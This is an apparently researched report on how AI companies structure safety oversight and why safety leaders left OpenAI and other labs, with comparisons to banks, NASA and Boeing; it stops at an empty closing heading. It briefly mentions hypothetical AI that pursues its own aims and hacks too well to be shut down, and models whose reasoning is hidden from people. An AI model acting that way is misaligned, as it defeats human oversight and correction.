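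Banks and AI companies have similar incentives. In both, the staff who take risks produce visible income, while the people who restrain them prevent losses that might never have occurred. The comparison is much weaker for measuring risks and refusing them. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on how often borrowers fail to repay and can turn down one loan among thousands without threatening the year's results. An AI company has no record of past catastrophes to help it estimate the risk of another, and it may release only a few major models a year, so blocking one has much larger consequences for the company.

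US regulators acted without conclusive proof that independence helps. Rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014 require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer stays close to daily business but can also take warnings directly to the committee.

### NASA's dependent safety staff

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in 2026. That October, he argued that AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson also wanted AI companies to rely on experts from nuclear power and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's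 *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Spaceflight and aviation offer useful lessons about safety leaders, though many come from failures.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers who suspected damage tried three times to get the wing photographed in orbit but failed each time, in part because managers saw no need for photographs.

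The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in the first volume of its *Report*, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings, but they were passive and didn't give worried engineers a way to raise their concerns. The shuttle programme paid for the safety organisation that was supposed to check it. The safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so they had little basis for contradicting the programme's managers. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

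NASA could have corrected this after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but safety staff at its centres still depended on the programmes for money. The shuttle therefore had only nominally independent oversight for more than a decade before Columbia was lost.

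The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or launch dates. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

The lesson about money applies well to AI companies, whose safety staff need computing power as well as salaries. Under a merged structure, the head of research may decide how much computing power they get. A safety leader who has to ask researchers for chips to test the researchers' model is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff in 2003. A company could fix this by reserving a share of its computing power for safety tests and requiring the board's consent to reduce that share.

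The lesson about technical requirements is harder to apply to AI companies, which change their models every few months and have few agreed standards. Columbia was on the shuttle programme's 113th flight, and NASA had detailed specifications that a technical authority could enforce. An independent official at OpenAI could refuse an exception to a clear rule, such as one that every agent must run without internet access, but would find it much harder to enforce the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is a matter of judgement.

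NASA's experience also supports part of the argument for integration. Its safety staff lacked the analytical ability to question the programme's conclusions, and a better reporting line alone wouldn't have fixed that. An AI safety department that can't run its own tests on an unfinished model would have the same weakness, even if it reported to the board.

### Boeing's safety office

Boeing is a closer commercial match. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

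Some Boeing engineers who worked on the 737 MAX also checked its safety on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees doing this work had perceived possible undue pressure. The FAA gave these employees formal authority, but Boeing still set their pay and made decisions about their careers.

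In September 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing created a Product and Services Safety organisation to review safety across the company and investigate complaints of undue pressure. Its head reported both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board. Boeing also changed its reporting lines so that all engineers reported up to the chief engineer. Many had previously reported to the managers of particular businesses. In 2021, the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

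In January 2024, more than four years after Boeing set up its safety office, a panel covering an unused door came off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

An expert panel convened by the FAA, which had started work before the accident, published its review of Boeing a month later. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and made 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. It also found that Boeing's changes had made it harder for managers to interfere with the engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and layoffs.

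The missing bolts don't show that the new office was useless. Boeing created it after a design failure, whereas the missing bolts were a manufacturing error, and nobody can say how many other problems it prevented. The panel's finding about pay is more useful evidence for AI companies because it concerns the weakness that a new reporting line was supposed to remove. OpenAI could have a safety leader report to the board and still let Glaese or Chen decide that person's bonus and equity.

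The comparison is also weaker because Boeing's safety staff had a regulator's support when they objected. A new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers. A safety leader at an AI company usually has much less outside support, which makes protection inside the company more important.

### Scoring AI safety leaders by the bank measures

The table applies measures from the bank studies to the safety leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses Ellul and Yerramilli's four measures of a risk officer's standing and the reporting line from Aebi, Sabato and Schmid. The last row, which isn't from either study, covers a problem that is less common in banks, where the chief risk officer doesn't normally run the trading desk as well.

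| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named officer for catastrophic risk | Partly: Jain leads safety, but no one is publicly named as Head of Preparedness | Yes: the Responsible Scaling Officer, probably Jared Kaplan |
| Executive rank | Glaese is a vice president; Jain's formal rank is unclear | Yes, by title: Kaplan is chief science officer |
| Among the five best-paid executives | Unknown | Not established |
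| Total pay relative to the chief executive's | Unknown | Not established |
| Reports directly to the board | No sign of it: Jain reports to Glaese | Partly: sends Risk Reports to the board together with the chief executive |
| Also leads the research under review | Glaese does; no sign that Jain does | Kaplan does |

Pay would be a poor measure of a safety leader's power at OpenAI, even if the company published it. A tax filing by OpenAI's nonprofit put Altman's pay for 2023 at about $76,000, and he told the US Senate that year that he held no equity in the company. OpenAI advertised the Head of Preparedness job at up to $555,000, roughly seven times Altman's pay. On the bank index, that ratio would indicate a very powerful safety leader, but the last person in the job held it for about half a year. The ratio is informative in banks because their chief executives are usually paid a great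 deal.

At Anthropic, the answer would depend almost entirely on equity. Someone with the same $555,000 salary and no shares would have earned about 3% of Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025. Kaplan's stake as a founder gives him far more influence than that salary would, but it isn't the kind of independence the bank index was designed to measure.

OpenAI scores badly on the reporting line because a warning from its biology lead may have to pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman. Anthropic scores better on most of the measures that can be filled in from public facts. Its officer has a high rank and a regular way to reach the directors. But a risk officer's rank helps only if the officer wants to use it, and the last row shows that Kaplan has the same conflict of interest as Glaese. The bank measures would not capture that conflict at all.

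OpenAI could therefore keep much of what it gained from the July merger and still protect Jain's judgement. She could keep working under Glaese day to day while the board's Safety and Security Committee set her pay, heard from her without other managers present, and had to approve her removal. Large US banks have a similar double reporting line. Anthropic has a different problem, because Kaplan has the standing that Jain lacks but also runs research. It could give the RSO's duties to another senior person who doesn't run research, but it would have to find someone its founders would listen to as readily as they listen to one another.

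## Why have safety leaders left OpenAI?

Safety leaders have left OpenAI for different reasons. Jan Leike and David Robinson said publicly that the company wasn't careful enough. John Schulman said he had no such complaint and wanted to do more technical work. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, and Chloé Bakalar left without a public explanation. Much of the evidence is what people said when they left, and until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements gave them a strong financial reason not to criticize the company.

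### The departures that founded Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research and a former leader of its safety work, was leaving. The company said that he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research than on products, and that it supported them. They founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark, its former policy director.

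The newsletter Obsolete repeats a report that the group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI after trying to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive, over safety concerns. Anthropic disputes this. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its turn toward commerce. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave and pursue your own.

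Amodei's private notes from his time at OpenAI are much harsher. In them he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The New Yorker obtained more than 200 pages of the notes for an April 2026 investigation, which the newsletter Tech Brew summarised. In 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest, Amodei's main safety demand concerned a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under that clause, if a rival came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI would stop competing and help the rival. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. As the deal closed, Amodei found out that Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause.

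The notes and the interview are compatible. Amodei could have accepted the idea of a deal with Microsoft, objected to one of its terms, and lost trust in Altman over how the deal came about. The notes are probably the better guide to his feelings because he wrote them at the time, before he led a competing company, but they give only his side of the argument.

### Superalignment and its computing power

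OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. The usual training methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, which they can't do reliably when the model is much better at the subject than they are.

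OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to use over the four years. The promise was unusual because safety researchers normally compete for chips with colleagues building the next product. Alignment research also needs a lot of computing power, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received the 20% of computing power it expected. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the actual share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own figure.

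The promise was vague enough to leave some room for dispute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, entitling the team to 20,000. If the company tripled its total by the following spring, those 20,000 chips would be less than 7% of the new total, so a share below 20% wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken the promise. But for 20,000 chips to be only 2%, the total would have had to grow tenfold in ten months, which is very unlikely. OpenAI could also have meant to provide most of the computing power later, but that would have been of limited use to a team with a four-year deadline.

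Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. Three days later, Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and had found it harder and harder to get its research done.

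On the day Leike published his criticisms, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and would fold its work into the company's other research. Altman replied on X that he was very sad to see Leike go. He agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. In a longer post the next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record and promised rigorous testing and further safety research, but they didn't answer the complaint about computing power.

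Leike's departure is the best-supported case of a safety leader leaving OpenAI over resources. He made the complaint himself, OpenAI didn't publicly dispute it when it replied to him, and two news organisations later reported a large shortfall. It's less clear whether more chips would have kept him, because he also described a wider disagreement about security, monitoring and preparation for future models.

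Sutskever's reasons are much less clear. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", but he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 before changing his mind, and Obsolete reports that he never returned to the office. He then founded the company Safe Superintelligence, which suggests he did not think OpenAI was the best place to make superintelligence safe.

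In 2026, the New Yorker asked to speak with OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A company representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's remark may just have been clumsy, since OpenAI did have people working on alignment and catastrophic risk, but it suggests that existential safety had lost the standing it had when the company promised the work a fifth of its computing power.

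### The exit agreements

Just after Leike resigned, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed one reason so few former employees had criticised the company. OpenAI asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to Obsolete, that equity was often the vast majority of a person's total pay, and the practice went back to at least 2019.

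Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later spoke about the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. Few people can afford to give up that much, and someone with a mild complaint has little reason to do so just to voice it.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading the relevant part, but he was still responsible for them. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise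 the company, unless the promise was mutual.

Friendly farewells from before the change are therefore weak evidence that someone left on good terms. This applies from 2019 onward and includes the Anthropic founders' departure, although it isn't known which founders signed the agreements. Sutskever's praise for OpenAI also came a few days before the company released people from them.

Statements made since then deserve more weight, but departing staff still have reasons to be discreet. They must still protect trade secrets. Many own equity, which is worth less if OpenAI does badly, and they may want to work with the company again. These pressures mostly discourage criticism, so a safety leader's public complaint is more informative than a polite goodbye.

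### Schulman and the shrinking AGI safety staff

John Schulman, another founder of OpenAI, led its alignment work after Leike left. He moved to Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

It's reasonable to believe Schulman, because he made this statement after OpenAI had dropped the exit agreements, and he didn't need to mention support at all. His next move also fits his explanation. In February 2025, after only about six months at Anthropic, he left for the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Someone who changes jobs that quickly may just be looking for the work and colleagues that suit him best.

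But OpenAI was losing many other researchers in Schulman's field when he left. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo said people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest. He suspected that many of them shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and wasn't ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish.

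Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete. By Kokotajlo's count, the share working on AGI safety would have fallen from roughly 4% to 1%. The estimate is rough because he had left in April 2024 and the boundary of "AGI safety" is unclear. He acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, and that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar work on other teams.

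An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. As quoted by Goldman, the spokesperson didn't dispute the numbers. Some prominent researchers wouldn't regard the loss as serious even if the numbers were exact. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought at the time that fears about AI's threat to humanity were exaggerated and that AGI was decades away.

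### Brundage and AGI Readiness

In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as senior adviser for AGI readiness after more than six years at OpenAI. His team studied whether the company and the world were prepared to develop, use and govern increasingly capable AI. He concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders.

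Brundage said he was leaving because he could have more influence as an independent researcher. OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much" for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable in a company. He had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his new work, and he encouraged others to stay, calling it a place where employees could have a very large effect.

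Obsolete suggests that Brundage may have been more worried than he sounded. If he believed that public criticism would drive other careful people away from OpenAI, he had a good reason to be polite. This is possible but hard to test, because any friendly resignation would fit the theory. His complaint about publishing needs less guesswork because he made it openly, and it resembles what Kokotajlo had said two months earlier.

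OpenAI closed AGI Readiness when Brundage left. Its economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others joined various teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam, another long-serving employee, to transfer some of the projects to a new team called Mission Alignment.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, resigned soon afterwards. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was troubled by how the culture had changed since many important colleagues left, and thought she could do more for safety outside the company. Her case shows how one departure can lead to another, since a researcher who joined OpenAI to work with particular people may have much less reason to stay once they have gone.

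### Mission Alignment and Achiam

Altman put Achiam in charge of Mission Alignment in September 2024, on the day Murati announced she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The company called this a routine reorganisation (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

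Mission Alignment was a small group that promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, while Superalignment did technical research on controlling future models and was promised enormous computing power. It is therefore misleading to compare them, as Panda does when it describes Mission Alignment as the second core safety team that OpenAI had disbanded, and as Gizmodo does when it says the team seems to have succeeded Superalignment. Closing Mission Alignment probably had much less effect on the safety of any particular model than closing Superalignment did. But Mission Alignment had taken over some of AGI Readiness's projects, and OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what became of those projects.

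Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", studying how AI would change the world and working on policy toward governments. In July, he announced that he would leave at the end of the month. The Taiwanese journalist 莊 reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老* that Achiam said he had no special reason for leaving. He had been thinking about it for a long time, and the moment felt right. He had joined as an intern nine years earlier, and he believed he could also contribute to safe AGI from outside a leading AI company.

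Achiam's explanation is believable, because nine years is a long time to work at an AI company. He had also lost his team five months before he left. OpenAI didn't dismiss him, but it had moved him from running a team to a job that was easier to leave.

Other people working on the effects of OpenAI's products left around this time. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, left in late 2025 and joined Leike's team at Anthropic. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided in ChatGPT to an unprecedented degree, and that OpenAI's promises to protect them would weaken once the company depended on advertising. Hitzig objected to how OpenAI made money, a separate issue from whether it could control its models.

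### Beiermeister and the three dismissed researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. The company told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was absolutely false.

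Before her dismissal, Beiermeister had opposed OpenAI's planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The company shelved the mode in March, after advisers and investors had also objected. Companies sometimes use a personnel complaint to remove a critic, but critics can also break workplace rules. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the evidence, so the reason for her dismissal can't be confirmed.

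More is publicly known about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that September, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were not leaders, but their case affects what a safety leader can learn from staff. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models. It believed the information had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal.

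OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people.

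OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the leak, since competitors would pay a lot for the designs. Self-deleting messages also make it harder for an employee to prove that a conversation was innocent. But the company's explanation for Wang's dismissal is confusing. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

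Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In his farewell message two years before, Brundage had told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the consequences of raising a concern. Staff would find that harder to believe after seeing colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell outside assessors, as Korbak has asked.

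### Bakalar and Robinson

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, citing the Financial Times). Neither she nor OpenAI appears to have given a reason.

Bakalar's departure came only weeks after Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced theirs. But commercial executives were leaving too. Within about a month, OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave. This turnover makes it harder to infer anything about safety from the date Bakalar left. An unnamed source told Axios that people saw the wider departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, but that description can't safely be applied to her.

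Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, announced his resignation in The Atlantic in early October 2026 under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without the care its models now needed.

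In an interview carried by WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that releasing models and then correcting their faults had worked well for chatbots, but was no longer enough for agents that act in the world and may be able to attack power or water systems. He wanted the kind of redundancy that protects airline passengers when a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box. His greatest fear was a system that pursued its own aims and was too good at hacking for people to shut it down, though he thought this was probably still some way off.

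OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and holding models back when it needed to slow down. It had paused training more than once that year and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the last claim. Robinson and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether the company can keep learning from failures. OpenAI could repair its systems after the Hugging Face break-in because the damage was limited. Robinson objects that if a sufficiently capable model caused the failure, the company might not get the chance to make repairs.

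He had overseen the reports for 12 launches, so he was well placed to judge how carefully OpenAI worked, though less so to judge how close the technology was to escaping control. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the researchers' findings to outsiders. It also says he was sceptical of both the great promises and the catastrophic warnings about AI when he arrived in 2023, but came to think he couldn't dismiss the warnings. That makes him more persuasive than someone who had expected disaster from the start.

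According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought that in principle he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. Less than three weeks after Robinson's essay appeared, Aleksander Madry, the first Head of Preparedness, announced his return to OpenAI. Both men thought the technology had entered a more dangerous period. The chief scientist had personally invited Madry to work on the company's strategy, which probably made change from inside look more achievable to him than to Robinson.

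### Sorting the cases

Leike and Campbell each appear in two rows of the table because a person can both disagree with a company's priorities and lose resources or a team.

| Reason | Who | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over priorities | Leike, Robinson, Campbell; probably Amodei | Strong for the first three, who said so publicly; Amodei's public and private accounts differ |
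| Loss of resources | Leike | Strong that his team was short of computing power; the exact share comes from press reports |
| A team closed | Campbell, Achiam | Both left after OpenAI closed their teams; Achiam gave no special reason |
| Dismissal | Beiermeister; Korbak, Balesni and Wang | The dismissals are certain, but both sides dispute the reasons |
| A better offer or more suitable work | Schulman, Brundage; possibly Vallone | Good for Schulman and Brundage, who explained their choices |
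| No clear stated reason | Sutskever, Bakalar | Sutskever's conduct suggests a disagreement; Bakalar's reasons are unknown |

Headlines overstate how often a team's closure caused its leader to leave. The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams closed as their leaders left, and only Achiam lost his team before leaving. OpenAI seems to have organised much of this work around particular people instead of filling their posts, so a resignation could end a programme.

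Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went to Anthropic to continue working on safety, and Brundage went on to study AI policy independently. Even those who left on good terms had decided they could do this work better elsewhere, which should worry OpenAI more than the ordinary loss of staff to a competitor.

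## Do safety leaders leave other AI companies for the same reasons?

Some people who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that AI companies are moving too fast, which is also the most common complaint at OpenAI. Other departures had different causes. Google lost two leaders of its AI ethics research after a dispute over a paper, Microsoft and Meta broke up whole teams, and several people resigned from Google over military contracts. Few of those who left publicly had run a safety department, so there is less evidence about safety leaders than the number of headlines suggests.

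### Google's ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as biased software. In 2020, they wrote a paper with several others on the dangers of large language models, including how much energy the models use and how they tend to repeat prejudices in the text they learn from. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, such as being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her.

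Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that Gebru had submitted it too late for a proper review. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, but he didn't say the decision was wrong.

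Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, which could be consistent with Google's account.

Google then put its responsible AI research teams under one vice president, Marian Croak. In May, after Google had lost the people who led its ethics research, she said she would double the staff to about 200. But the dispute had been about whether Google's researchers could publish findings the company disliked, and a larger staff doesn't settle that. Miles Brundage later had a similar complaint about OpenAI, although he left by choice.

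### Teams that Microsoft and Meta broke up

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to seven in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, during 10,000 job cuts across the company. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the 2022 cut to its members. He said senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

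Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI overall. That May, it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The closure affected seven jobs, equal to about 5% of the full-time count, so it doesn't show that Microsoft had given up on responsible AI. However, former members of the closed team told Platformer that product teams often couldn't see how the central office's principles applied to them, and that the closed team's job had been to explain this.

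Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. OpenAI made the same case for integration when it merged safety with research in 2026, and the same objection applies.

Meta later reduced other checks. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Meta also created new safety posts. By February 2026, Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether she can delay a release. None of these changes involved a safety leader resigning in protest.

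### xAI's missing safety staff

In January 2026, xAI faced international criticism because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. CNN reported that three people with safety duties had announced they were leaving xAI in the weeks before the scandal grew. They were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a safety team working on later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. They don't appear to have publicly blamed xAI's safety record for their departures.

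The following month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Elon Musk, who runs the company, replied to similar criticism on X that safety was everyone's job and that a separate department would exist only to reassure outsiders. He was defending the absence of a strong safety department rather than denying it.

xAI was also losing many people who had no safety role. That month, two more of its founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that they were leaving, which meant that half of the original 12 had gone since the company's launch in 2023, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. That is a loss of more than 20% a year among people with every financial reason to stay. In a company with such high turnover, three safety departures would be unremarkable if xAI had replaced the people who left. It doesn't appear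 to have named successors or said how many safety staff it has.

### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

As of early December 2026, no head of safety at Google DeepMind appears to have resigned publicly over safety. The public cases involve researchers and engineers, and the best-documented case is about how a customer would use the models.

Alex Turner worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years and resigned in June 2026. That April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying for months to prevent this. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms to restrict autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at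 the time, passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but Turner says nothing came of it.

Others left over the same issue. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, doubted that Google could monitor how the military used its models in classified settings, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, gives staff channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* reported that the most senior person known to have resigned over the contracts was René Mayrhofer, but he was director of security for the Android platform and was not responsible for the safety of AI models.

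These resignations are good evidence of a disagreement about values but weak evidence about how well DeepMind tests its models, because a company could test a model thoroughly, keep it under control and still sell it to an army.

*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google would also move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. A policy department doesn't build models, so the team may face less pressure from researchers. But it will probably find it harder to see unfinished models, and its new managers have their own interest in how Google looks to governments.

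### Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team, which studied misuse and chatbots' tendency to flatter users. He resigned in February 2026, days after the company released Claude Opus 4.6, and planned to take a degree in poetry. In his letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and several connected crises. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

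Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards, although Eastern Eye called him a "safety chief" in its headline. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company had helped several AI companies become much safer.

Sharma didn't publicly name any model that Anthropic had released too soon or any test it had skipped. The letter could describe a serious conflict over safety or the ordinary compromises of a fast-growing company. He planned to study poetry, so he may also have left because he wanted a different life.

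Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with no leadership post, resigned that September and drew far more attention. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused the companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

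Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is more useful evidence than the resignation because he still worked for Anthropic and had good reason to defend it. It also suggests that staff there could openly criticise their employer's readiness.

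Coxon's complaint applied to the whole industry. Someone who thinks no company should be building such systems would resign from even the most careful one, so his departure is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

### How much can a departure prove?

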